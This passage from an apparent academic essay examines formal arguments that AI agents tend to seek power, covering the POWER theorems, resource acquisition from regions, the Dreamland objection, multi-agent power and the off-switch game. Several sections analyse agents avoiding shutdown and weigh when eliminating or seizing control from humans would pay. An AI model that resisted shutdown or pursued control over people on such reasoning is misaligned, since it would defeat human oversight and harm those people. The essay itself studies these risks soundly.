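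So it matters whether different shutdowns count as the same outcome. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the "game over" state shows the final position on the board, so deaths in different corners of the maze are different end states. The player tends to avoid dying immediately because that would rule out thousands of other end states, but many of those are also deaths. The theorem therefore shows that most reward functions make it worth avoiding immediate death, but not that most make it worth surviving indefinitely.

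### Counting the states

Several people objected to Turner that the approach depends on how we divide the world into states. If one action leads to three end states and another to only one, we could say that the single end state is really a million states that look alike to us. Optimal policies would then tend to choose the second action.

Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that we can't choose how to divide the world into states. An AI system receives its observations in a definite form, such as an image of the game screen, and that form and the workings of the environment together determine the states. To say that being killed by the red ghost is "5 googolplex" different states is to make a claim about how the system encodes what it sees, and in Pac-Man that claim is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

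This is a good answer for a system that already exists, but it is less helpful for predicting what a future system will do, since we would have to know how that system will represent the world. The choice of representation can also matter a great deal. Suppose a patient robot can reach three end states if it avoids shutdown and one if it doesn't. If its camera can distinguish nine positions in which it could be lying after a shutdown, that one end state becomes nine, and its probability of avoiding shutdown falls from 3/4 to 1/4. Turner points out that sharper sensors make no difference if they multiply the end states on both sides by the same number. When a reader objected that we may have a detailed model of one part of the world and only a rough model of the rest, Turner replied that he had only the start of a theory about this.

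Turner also quotes a critic who imagined a student writing down everything she does in a blog that no one reads. If the blog is part of the state, no two histories lead to the same state. Every state then has equal power, as long as she has the same number of actions available everywhere, and there is no tendency to go to one place over another. Shutdown is still different, because a student who has been shut down can't write any more entries. If she stays active for ten more steps with two actions at each, she can reach 1,024 different final versions of the blog, compared with one if she shuts down now. Recording everything therefore increases the advantage of staying active.

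But both calculations have the same weakness that Gallow's model had with the tea leaves. A robot that can distinguish nine ways of lying on the floor may care less about the differences between them than about the difference between lying on the floor and building a bridge.

### Taking resources from regions

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already studied resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using a model with no distribution over goals. An agent with a known utility function acts in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, it divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions change the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones, which it can then move elsewhere.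 The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a *cheap lunch* if it returns everything the agent puts in and produces something extra. For example, solar panels take energy to build but later produce more than that. A *free lunch* needs no investment at all. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that it assigns the same utility to all of the region's possible states. The first theorem is that if the region offers a cheap lunch, and the agent's best plan for the other regions leaves enough resources free to start it, then at least one of the agent's optimal plans takes resources from the region. The second is that if those resources would let the agent do better in the other regions than it could by taking none, then *every* optimal plan takes resources from the region.

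A third theorem covers agents that care somewhat about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most *c* to the agent, and the region's resources would improve the agent's results elsewhere by more than *c*, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits. The agent likes ones. It can burn any 0 or 1, which permanently destroys the bit and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. Suppose there are two regions of three bits. The first reads 000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. The second reads 111, and each 1 there is worth *w*. Without touching the second region, the agent can burn one of the zeros in the first and use the energy to turn another into a 1. It could do better by burning bits in the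 second region:

| Value of *w* | Bits burned in the second region | Ones in the first region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| above 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent burns nothing in the second region only if it cares more about ones there than about ones in the first. The third theorem guarantees interference when *w* is below 2/3, but in this example the agent interferes whenever *w* is below 1.

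Even an agent that cares a lot about a region may change it. Suppose the people living in the second region, whose bits are 101, like it as it is. If *w* is above 1, the agent will burn a bit in the first region to turn their 0 into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent either uses a region for its resources or rearranges it to suit the agent's own values.

They use this to answer the suggestion that a very capable system would ignore us because there is so much more energy in space. By their estimate, a square metre of land on Earth receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. An agent that could get more elsewhere might still take the Earth's resources too, so anyone defending the suggestion would have to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by doing so.

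The model makes that hard to show, because it leaves out some of the drawbacks, such as delay. Only the final state matters to the agent, so it loses nothing by taking a thousand steps to gather resources first. Gallow's agent that wants to bring you milk as soon as possible doesn't fit the model, and it would have no use for a solar panel that takes until next year to return the energy used to make it. The condition that the plan for the other regions must leave enough resources free also matters. If the agent has one fleet of machines and can put it to better use in the asteroid belt, the resources on Earth aren't a cheap lunch until the fleet is free.

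In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2024) finds the results plausible but not very new. He says that he doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, so it isn't surprising that an agent that cares nothing for us would treat us badly. He adds that someone has to choose the weights in the model, and that designers could easily give a high weight to the region where people live.

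Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how likely indifference is. If an agent's utilities are random draws from a continuous distribution, exact indifference to a region has probability zero, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the third theorem and on how much the agent cares about the region. But a high weight on the region doesn't protect the people in it unless the agent also ranks the region's states roughly as they do. The people who like 101, for example, would be worse off with a higher weight on ones.

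### Dreamland

In the 2026 version of his paper, Thorstad uses Turner and colleagues' own theorem to object to their argument. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Every state there is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The second theorem then implies that, for most distributions of rewards, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

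If rewards are independent and uniform, the probability that a very patient agent chooses Dreamland rises with the number of states in Dreamland. A Dreamland with one state is just a shutdown state, and the agent chooses it with probability 24 per cent. The probability is 76 per cent with ten states and 97 per cent with 100.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger they describe is easy to remove, because we could tell artificial agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he says they would have to give up their style of argument to make it. If a hundred ways of counting sheep deserve no more attention than a single shutdown state, we can't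 infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

A defender who takes the first option can accept the theorem and still deny that Dreamland would make us safe. People build agents for particular jobs, such as running a warehouse, and the reward for that job depends on what happens in the warehouse. If every state in Dreamland has the same low reward, the agent will not go there, however many states Dreamland has. The theorem covers all rearrangements of the rewards, most of which would make the agent useless for its job. This answers the claim that Dreamland would make us safe, but the defender can't then assume, when discussing shutdown, that the agent's actual rewards are typical of the rearrangements.

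Another reply is that Dreamland is permanent only because Thorstad stipulates it. A real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and people can unplug it. An agent that wanted to count sheep for ever would have a reason to stop them, so it might not be harmless. The objection requires a guarantee that nothing outside could interrupt Dreamland. Somebody who provided one would answer the worry, but that is much harder than telling the agent about Dreamland.

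The second option seems better to me than Thorstad allows, though it changes the argument. Suppose that all dream states share nine tenths of their reward, and only the other tenth varies independently. A patient agent that faces the same two rooms will then enter Dreamland with a probability of at most 26 per cent, however large Dreamland is. That is hardly more than the 24 per cent for a single shutdown state. If the dream states share half of their reward, the limit is 45 per cent. So we can account for the similarity between states and still calculate how often the agent avoids shutdown.

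The defender can no longer get the answer by counting states. These figures assume that rewards are independent across the states in the two rooms, but mostly not across those in Dreamland. If the agent also regarded everything in both rooms as much the same, it would in effect be choosing between two or three things, and its tendency to avoid shutdown would be weaker. The defender therefore needs to argue that the outcomes an agent can bring about while active differ more, *by the agent's own standards*, than the ways of being shut down do. This is plausible for an agent that wants something in the outside world, because a machine can't build bridges once it is switched off, however that happens, while an active one can build many different bridges or none. But it is a claim about what agents are likely to care about, and the symmetries of a Markov decision process can't establish it.

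## Making the outcome independent of an opponent's choices

In the theorems about reward, only one agent makes decisions, and everything else in its world follows fixed probabilities. An agent that shares its world with an opponent can also improve its prospects by taking away some of the opponent's options, so that less of the outcome depends on the opponent's choices.

### Raising the worst case

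Suppose a lobbyist's rival controls the airport committee and will pick the site himself. The lobbyist values the north site at 10, the east site at 6 and the west site at 1. Her rival ranks them in the opposite order, so he will pick west. If she can remove west from the list, he will pick east, and she gains 5. If she can remove east as well, he has to pick north. Removing only north gains her nothing, because he would not have picked it anyway.

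In general, suppose the opponent can bring about any outcome in a set B, and the agent can cut this down to a smaller set A. Then

agent's utility for the worst outcome in A ≥ agent's utility for the worst outcome in B,

because the worst outcome in A is also in B. The walker with several paths gets the best outcome in her own set, which can't get worse when the set grows. An agent facing an opponent gets the worst outcome in the opponent's set, which can't get worse when that set shrinks.

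This inequality is as trivial as the walker's, and predicting that the lobbyist will act on it requires four more premises. First, her rival's preferences must be opposed to hers. If he ranked the sites as she does, he would build in the north, and striking sites off his list could only do harm. Second, he must be able and willing to pick the site that suits him best. If he picks at random, striking off west raises her average from 5.7 to 8, a gain of 2.3 instead of 5. Third, what she gives up must be worth less than what she gains, so she shouldn't trade favors worth 6 for a gain of 5. Fourth, he must not respond in a way that leads to worse outcomes. If losing the western site leads him to attack her other projects, she hasn't reduced the harm he can do.

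By the same argument, the rival has as much reason to take options away from her as she has to take them away from him.

### What it is worth to change who picks

Suppose *n* outcomes are still possible, and the agent's utilities for them are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On average, the *n* utilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps. So the agent's expected utility is *n*/(*n* + 1) if it picks its best outcome, 1/2 if the outcome is drawn at random with equal chances, and 1/(*n* + 1) if an opponent picks the agent's worst outcome. Each number is also the probability that the agent would give up another single outcome to have one of the *n* picked in that way, because a uniform utility falls below any value *v* between 0 and 1 with probability *v*.

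The differences between them are what the agent would pay, on average, to move the choice from one hand to another:

| Outcomes | Opponent to random draw | Random draw to agent | Opponent to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| *n* | (*n* − 1)/(2(*n* + 1)) | (*n* − 1)/(2(*n* + 1)) | (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) |

Because the distribution is symmetric, half of the gain comes from taking the choice away from the opponent and half from giving it to the agent. Suppose instead that the utilities are exponential with a mean of 1, so that a few outcomes are far better than the rest. With nine outcomes, moving the choice from the opponent to a random draw then raises expected utility by 0.89, and moving it from the random draw to the agent raises it by another 1.83. An agent with such utilities gains more from getting control itself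 than from denying it to an opponent. The reverse is true if a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

These are averages over agents. An agent that knows its own utilities would give up at most the difference in utility between its best outcome and its worst, which may be very small.

An agent that can't take over the whole choice may still be able to remove some of the opponent's options. With *n* outcomes and uniform utilities, each time the agent removes the worst remaining outcome, its expected result rises by 1/(*n* + 1). If there are nine outcomes, it must remove four to do as well as it would with a random draw. Removing eight leaves only its favorite, which in effect makes the choice its own. But the agent has to know which outcomes are worst. Removing one of the nine at random raises its expected result only from 0.10 to 0.11, because the opponent can probably still choose the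 outcome he wanted, or another that is nearly as bad for the agent.

### When neither side sees the other's choice

In these examples, the opponent chooses after the agent has finished changing his options. In many conflicts, though, both sides choose without knowing what the other will do. Suppose an agent hides a document in one of three drawers, and a searcher has time to open one. If the agent always uses the same drawer, the searcher may learn this and find the document every time. If the agent picks a drawer at random, it keeps the document with probability 2/3 whichever drawer she opens, and no other way of hiding it guarantees a better chance.

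By hiding the document at random in one of the three drawers, the agent makes the outcome independent of the searcher's choice without removing any of her options. She has the same chance of finding it whichever drawer she opens, but that chance is still 1/3. If the agent can lock one drawer against her, it can keep the document there and never lose it. A fourth drawer that she can open would raise its chance of keeping the document only from 2/3 to 3/4, so removing one of the searcher's options is worth more to the agent here than gaining another of its own. If the searcher could instead nail a drawer shut so that the agent couldn't use it, the agent's chance would fall to 1/2.

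Hiding and searching is a constant-sum game, meaning the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Taking an action away from the opponent in such a game never lowers the payoff the agent can guarantee itself, because the opponent's most harmful reply to each of the agent's options is no more harmful than before. In other games, an agent can end up worse off when the other player has fewer options.

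### Power in constant-sum games

Stavrianos's post *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, written under Turner's mentorship, extended formal power to situations with several players. It models these situations as Bayesian games. Each player first receives a random type, which determines her goal, and everyone knows the probabilities of the types. The players then choose their actions independently. A player's strategy specifies what she does for each type she might have, and it can include random choices.

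A player's power is the expected reward of her best action for each type she might have, averaged over those types, with the other players' strategies held fixed. It measures how well she could do, and her actual strategy may do worse.

The theorem applies when the players' rewards add up to the same total, *c*, whatever their types and actions. Their powers then add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player of any type could do better by changing only her own action. This follows because each player's power is at least as great as her expected reward, and the two are equal only if she is already responding as well as she can to the others. The expected rewards add up to *c*, so the powers add up to *c* if every player is responding this well and to more if any player is not.

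In Stavrianos's chess example, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and a draw counts as a win for Black, so the rewards always add up to zero. But two beginners can both have the power to win, because each plays badly enough that the best reply would easily beat them. When a player makes a mistake, we count the lost reward twice, once as reward she could have had and once as reward her opponent could take.

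To see the same thing in numbers, suppose the agent in the drawer example gets 1 if it keeps the document and the searcher gets 1 if she finds it, so that *c* = 1.

| The agent hides the document in | The searcher opens | Agent's power | Searcher's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer 1 | drawer 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| drawer 1 | a random drawer | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| drawer 1 | drawer 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
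| a random drawer | a random drawer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Stavrianos inferred a general principle from the theorem that he called power-scarcity, which holds that in games with several players, one player tends to gain power at another's expense. He also inferred that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. One reader, adamShimi, was "a bit underwhelmed" by this. He thought the theorem cleanly formalized the obvious point that when one player plays a constant-sum game better, the others are less able to get what they want.

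Turner replied that finding the right definition had taken him a long time. He had first thought of power as the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts. He had also expected the players' powers to add up to the same total whatever their strategies, so the theorem surprised him. He was most excited that they could now prove the intuitive conclusion using the same notion of power as in the single-agent theorems. On rereading the post, adamShimi realised that he had missed the point about holding the other strategies fixed, and said he was a bit more excited about the formalism.

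The theorem doesn't quite establish the claim that adamShimi found obvious. It establishes what the players' powers add up to once everyone is playing as well as they can against everyone else, not that the total falls with each improvement along the way. For example, suppose the agent always uses drawer 1, and the searcher switches from opening a random drawer to opening drawer 1 every time. Her reward rises from 1/3 to 1, but the agent's power also rises, from 2/3 to 1, because it could now keep the document for certain by using another drawer. The total power therefore rises from 5/3 to 2.

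The definition that Turner rejected is closer to what an agent needs when it faces a capable opponent. Against a searcher who always opens drawer 2, the agent has a power of 1, but it loses this as soon as she changes her habit. It can guarantee at most 2/3 whatever she does. For two players with known goals in a constant-sum game, the two measures agree at equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, a player can have a lot of power in Stavrianos's sense but very little security.

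### Goals that are merely different

Few pairs of agents have exactly opposed goals, as the players in a constant-sum game do. Stavrianos regarded such games as one extreme and hoped to express the scarcity of power as a function of how similar the players' goals are. He expected that an AI with goals roughly unrelated to ours would still have an incentive to compete with us for power.

A simple calculation supports him on this. Suppose another party will pick one of nine outcomes that affect an agent. Both parties' utilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *r* is the correlation between their utilities for the same outcome. The other party picks its own favorite, which is worth 1.485 to it on average, so the agent's expected utility is 1.485 × *r*.

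| How the other party's goals relate to the agent's | *r* | Agent's gain if a random draw picks instead | Agent's gain if it picks instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposed | −1 | 1.49 | 2.97 |
| partly opposed | −0.5 | 0.74 | 2.23 |
| unrelated | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| partly shared | 0.5 | −0.74 | 0.74 |
| identical | 1 | −1.49 | 0 |

If the other party's goals are unrelated to the agent's, the agent gains nothing by having chance settle the matter instead of the other party. The worst-case argument therefore applies only when their preferences are opposed. But the agent still gains by making the choice itself unless their goals are identical, so competition for control can arise whenever their preferences differ.

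This assumes that the two parties care about the same choice. Someone who wants to breed roses and someone who wants to write an opera can both do as they like. The researcher John Wentworth has suggested a reason why agents with unrelated goals might still come into conflict. An agent can control many things near it, but only a few of them affect anything far away, so agents that want to influence distant things will compete to control the same few things nearby. His example is a strategy video game in which players create, move and destroy many units and buildings. In the long run, these matter much less than a handful of resource counts, because making or destroying anything else takes resources.

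Suppose two landowners live above a dam. One wants to create a marsh for herons many miles downstream, and the other wants to run a mill there. They can rearrange their gardens in countless ways without affecting the river. Only the dam's sluice gate affects what happens downstream, so both want to control it. If the gate has ten settings, and each landowner's favorite is equally likely to be any of them, they will want different settings nine times out of ten.

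Wentworth's suggestion is about how the world works, so we can assess it without choosing a distribution over goals. He thought this feature largely determines whether instrumental convergence holds in a given world. It also explains why people fight over money, energy and land more than over the particular things they want to do with them. But it applies only to agents that care about distant things. A landowner who cares only about her own garden has no use for the gate. It also matters whether the two parties can divide what they compete for, since they can share a stock of timber but a gate has only one setting at a time.

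### Lineages that compete for power

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) uses an economic model of human societies to study whether one agent ends up in control when agents compete for the same resources. The model has *N* lineages, each with one player at a time. A new player inherits the lineage's stock of power, which decays at a fixed rate, and decides how quickly to add to it. The faster a player adds power, the more each further addition costs. Adding power may also cost less for players who already have more, but the results don't depend on this. The players then fight over one unit of resources, and the winner takes all of it.

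A player with power *x* wins with probability proportional to e^(λ*x*), where λ measures how strongly power affects the result. Only differences in power matter. With λ = 4, a player who is half a unit ahead of a single rival wins 88 per cent of the time, whether the two players have 1 and 0.5 units or 10 and 9.5.

If a player's present chance of winning is *p*, a little more power raises that chance at the rate λ*p*(1 − *p*). This rate is greatest when *p* is 1/2, so players gain most from extra power when they are evenly matched with all their rivals combined, and little when they are far ahead or far behind. Players in a small group who start with about the same power can drive one another up to the maximum. If one player starts well ahead, the others fall further behind, see less and less point in competing, and eventually let their power wear away.

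Papazyan proves that a society can have only three kinds of stable pattern: all the lineages have equal power (all at the maximum or all at zero), several have the maximum and the rest have none, or a single dictator has all the power. His main result is that equal sharing at the maximum becomes unstable once the group is large enough. In a group of *N* equals, each wins with probability 1/*N*, so the gain from a little more power is λ(*N* − 1)/*N*². With λ = 4, the gain is 1 for two players, 0.56 for six and 0.49 for seven. If the marginal cost of staying at full power is 0.5, six lineages can share power equally but seven can't.

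Dictatorships and small enough oligarchies can remain stable in groups of any size, as long as the limit on how much power a player can hold is high enough. Suppose the marginal cost of staying in power is 0.5 at every level, and starting to compete isn't worthwhile for the others. A dictator then maintains just enough power to win 85 per cent of the fights. This takes 0.89 units in a group of seven and 1.59 in a group of 100, because each additional powerless player has a small chance of winning.

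No player in this model can attack another player's stock of power or forbid another player to invest. The dictator reduces the effect of others' choices only by getting so far ahead that they stop trying. The others still win 15 per cent of the time, and the dictator has no reason to invest in a larger lead.

The conclusion depends on how far ahead the players look. In the main model, they care only about their own period, and the results are similar if they look ahead but are fairly impatient. If they are extremely patient, Papazyan finds that the only stable pattern is for everyone to have maximum power. Building up to full power requires a temporary sacrifice but brings permanent benefits, so nobody drops out. Patience makes an agent more inclined to keep its options open in Turner and colleagues' examples, and in Papazyan's model it also makes the agent's rivals harder to discourage.

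The model also assumes that power is rivalrous, since only one player can win each fight. Papazyan shows that it makes no difference if the players can first try to agree on how to divide the resources and fight if they fail. But they can't form alliances, which would give the weaker players a way to stop someone from getting too far ahead.

### Power that several agents can have at once

Power need not be scarce. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers best, but they are so deferential that if one suggested a different combination, the others would agree to it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order, in Tarsney's sense, because each could guarantee any result. None of them would gain by taking power from the others.

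Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one of them can then get its way only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Both conditions matter. If some friends ordering a pizza together wanted different toppings but were willing to defer, each would have absolute power. If they all insisted on mushrooms and green peppers, nobody could order anything else, but nobody would want to, so each friend would get the same pizza with absolute power or with none.

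But the friends' power is limited. If two of them suggest different pizzas at once, they can't both get their way, just as two beginners who both have the power to win at chess can't win the same game. Each friend also has this power only as long as the others defer to her. A friend with a severe peanut allergy might want a firmer guarantee than their deference, even if nobody wished her harm.

Shared goals don't guarantee power either. Stavrianos suspected that if all the players have identical rewards, their powers add up to the sum of what each would have in the best case. But suppose two friends want to meet and can't call each other, so each tosses a coin to choose between two cafés. Whichever café one of them goes to, she has only an even chance of finding the other there. Although their goals are identical and both could have had a power of 1, each has a power of 1/2 because they have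 no way to coordinate.

Gallow takes power to be the ability to pursue one's own ends without drawbacks. Since different ends call for different abilities, he sees no reason to think that an AI system's power and humanity's power are zero-sum. This is right as far as the definition goes, and it fits the rose breeder and the composer. But Wentworth's suggestion answers it, because the landowners also have unrelated ends and still can't both control the gate. Whether power is rivalrous therefore depends less on how we define it than on how many separate ways there are to influence what agents care about.

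### When removing others is a gamble

The most extreme way to make an outcome independent of other agents is to eliminate them. Gallow asks whether his results give a superintelligent agent with random desires a reason to eliminate humanity. People might threaten the agent's existence, so its bias towards having more choices later might seem to favor a future without them. Gallow answers that a future without people might contain very few choices, because other agents who deliberate tend to force the agent to make more decisions.

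This reply works well against an argument based on the number of later choices, but it is weaker against the worst-case argument, which is about how good the results are. For example, a chess player whose opponent resigns has no more moves to choose, but she has won the game.

The bias against leaving things to chance might also seem to favor a world without people, if such a world is more predictable. Gallow doubts that it would be. Even if it were, he says, the outcome of a plan to eliminate people might depend sensitively on their response. If nobody can predict it, the plan may leave more to chance than the alternatives.

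How others respond matters just as much to an agent that doesn't mind uncertainty. Suppose there are nine possible outcomes with independent, uniform utilities, and nobody is working for or against the agent, so its expected utility is 0.5. Trying to take sole control raises this to 0.9 if the agent succeeds, but lowers it to 0.1 if the agent fails, because the others then become its opponents. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Gallow notes that people may further an agent's aims as well as threaten them. If their help already gives the agent an expected utility of 0.8, the attempt needs a chance of success above 87.5 per cent.

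If the others are opponents who will choose the worst outcome, the agent expects only 0.1 if it does nothing. Trying to make the outcome independent of their choices is then worthwhile if the attempt has any chance of success, requires no sacrifice, and would make nothing worse if it failed. An agent that wrongly believes it has opponents will make the same calculation, and may turn people who had no quarrel with it into opponents.

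## When giving up an option or leaving a choice to others pays

An agent that maximises expected utility sometimes gives up an option or lets somebody else decide because it expects to do better that way, contrary to what the two claims about control predict. Each of these cases violates a premise of the arguments behind the claims, so the cases don't refute those arguments. But the premises often fail, especially when other people can see what the agent is able to do.

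### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose these are their payoffs, with hers first:

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| She goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver has reason to expect the other to give way, the natural equilibrium is for each to swerve with probability 2/3. Swerving then gives her 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3 on average, and going straight gives her 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so she can't gain by changing what she does. Now suppose she rips out her steering wheel and throws it out of the window, as a driver does in an example from Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*. If the other driver sees this, he knows he will get 2 by swerving and nothing by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 4.

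This is a commitment, because she gives up an option in order to change what the other driver will do. The argument that more options can't hurt assumes that adding an option doesn't change what the old acts lead to. That assumption fails here, because going straight ends in a crash one time in three while she can still swerve, but never once he knows that she can't.

Her move also goes against the second claim, about limiting the effect of others' choices. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) described a related group of tactics as "relinquishing the initiative", because they make the outcome depend solely on the other party's choice. Without a steering wheel, the driver depends on the other driver for her survival, although she could have guaranteed herself 2 by swerving. Her move works because their interests only partly conflict. He would like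 her to give way, but he wants to avoid a crash as much as she does. For the same reason, she would lose by taking away *his* choice. If she disabled his steering so that he had to go straight, she could do no better than swerve and get 2.

Commitment of this kind doesn't help in a constant-sum game, where no outcome is bad for both players. If an agent hiding a document visibly commits to one drawer, it only shows the searcher where to look. Schelling noted that rational players with full information can never gain by moving first in such games.

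Even in chicken, the tactic works only if the other driver notices. If he doesn't, he still swerves with probability 2/3, so she gets 8/3 as before, but the chance of a crash rises from 1/9 to 1/3. A partial commitment can also be worse than none. Suppose she can't remove the wheel but can arrange to pay a fine if she swerves. A fine of more than 2 works because she would then rather crash than swerve, and she never has to pay it. With a fine of 1, she would still swerve if she expected him to go straight. In the new mixed equilibrium, he swerves only a third of the time, and her average payoff falls to 4/3.

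The other danger is that both sides commit at the same time. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will pay no more than $16,000. If the seller knows about the bet, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the two are bargaining by post, she may already have signed a commitment to take no less than $19,000, and then there is no sale. The drivers face the same risk. Suppose each must decide whether to throw away the wheel before seeing whether the other has done so. Committing gives her 4 if he hasn't committed and 0 if he has, while keeping the wheel gives her 8/3 if he hasn't and 2 if he has. She should throw it away only if the chance that he is doing the same is below 40 per cent.

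### Letting someone else make the choice

People can also gain from being unable to do what somebody might force them to do. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote, but nobody has reason to threaten her over it. Secrecy has to be compulsory to protect her, because if she could choose to reveal her vote, someone could demand that she reveal it.

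An agent can also give up a choice by passing it to a delegate with different preferences. In one of Schelling's examples, a rival first picks left or right, and then the agent picks top or bottom. The result also affects a third person, who makes no choice.

| Outcome | Agent | Rival | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, top | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| left, bottom | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| right, top | 0 | 2 | 1 |
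| right, bottom | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If the agent keeps its choice, it will choose top if the rival picks left and bottom if the rival picks right. The rival therefore picks right and gets 5, leaving the agent with 1. If the agent irrevocably hands its choice to the third person, who prefers top whatever the rival picks, the rival does better by picking left, and the agent gets 5. Even if the agent had to pay the third person's stake of 2 out of its own winnings, it would keep 3.

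Sometimes both sides gain by leaving the choice to something neither of them controls. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes two people who can each claim or leave a valuable asset. Suppose it is worth 99 to whoever claims it alone, and each loses 1 if both claim it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims it with 99 per cent probability, and conflict is so frequent that each expects to gain nothing. If they let an arbitrator toss a coin instead, each expects 49.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because claiming the asset after losing the toss would mean a loss of 1.

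### Paying not to know

An agent may also want to restrict its own later self. In Gallow's example, Pay for Ignorance, an agent cares only about how many paperclips it has. At the first stage, it can give up 90 paperclips or none, and at the second it can give up 1 or none. Yesterday, a predictor who is never wrong examined the agent's program and gave the agent 100 paperclips if the program showed that it would give up the single paperclip at the second stage. If the agent gives up the 90, it won't learn the prediction before the second stage. Otherwise, the predictor will tell it.

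Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that one would be most glad to learn one had chosen. It will then give up the single paperclip only if it doesn't know the prediction. In that case, it would be glad to learn that it gives up the paperclip, since this is a sure sign that it already has the 100. If it knows the prediction, giving up the paperclip provides no new evidence and just leaves it with one fewer.

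| First stage | Second stage | Paperclips at the end |
|---|---|---|
| gives up 90 | gives up 1 | 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 |
| gives up none | gives up 1 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| gives up none | gives up none | 0 |

The best plan is to give up nothing at the first stage and one paperclip at the second, which leaves 99. A resolute agent follows this plan. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would abandon the plan once it knew the prediction, and that the predictor will have foreseen this too, so it expects the plan to leave it with nothing. It does better to give up 90 paperclips at the first stage to avoid learning the prediction, and end up with 9. If it could bind its later self to give up the single paperclip, it could learn the prediction and still get 99. Either way, the sophisticated agent gains by restricting what its later self can do or know.

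This case is an exception to Good's theorem about free evidence. The agent could ignore what it learns, but it knows that it won't. The theorem assumes that the agent will later follow the plan that is best now, and that assumption fails here even though the agent's desires never change.

Gallow says that the choice of evidential decision theory doesn't matter, but the example would need changing for an agent that considers only what its acts cause. Such an agent would keep the single paperclip whether or not it knew the prediction, so it would have no reason to give up anything to stay ignorant. The example also needs a very good predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, a sophisticated agent expects 100*a* − 91 if it gives up the 90 and 100(1 − *a*) if it doesn't, so giving up the 90 is better only when *a* is above 95.5 per cent. Such cases are therefore rare for people,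 though perhaps less rare for an agent whose program others can read.

### The off-switch game

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

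Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to an act being worth +1 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the human knows the act's value, she will allow it when it is +1 and stop it when it is −1, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6. The robot should therefore let her switch it off, because she will do so only when the act would be harmful.

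Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational and knows what the act is worth to her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare this to the result about free information, because the robot learns from the human's choice whether the act is good.

The worst-case argument for limiting the human's choices doesn't apply here, because she isn't the robot's opponent. Waiting for her also helps because her choice depends on what the act is worth. If lightning instead had a one-half chance of switching the robot off, whatever the act was worth, waiting would have an expected value of only 0.1, compared with 0.2 for acting at once, so the robot should act before the storm.

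People make mistakes, so suppose that the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*, which is more than the 0.2 from acting at once as long as *e* is below 0.4. Acting at once would do harm 40 per cent of the time, so the robot should wait if the human is wrong less often than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

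The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
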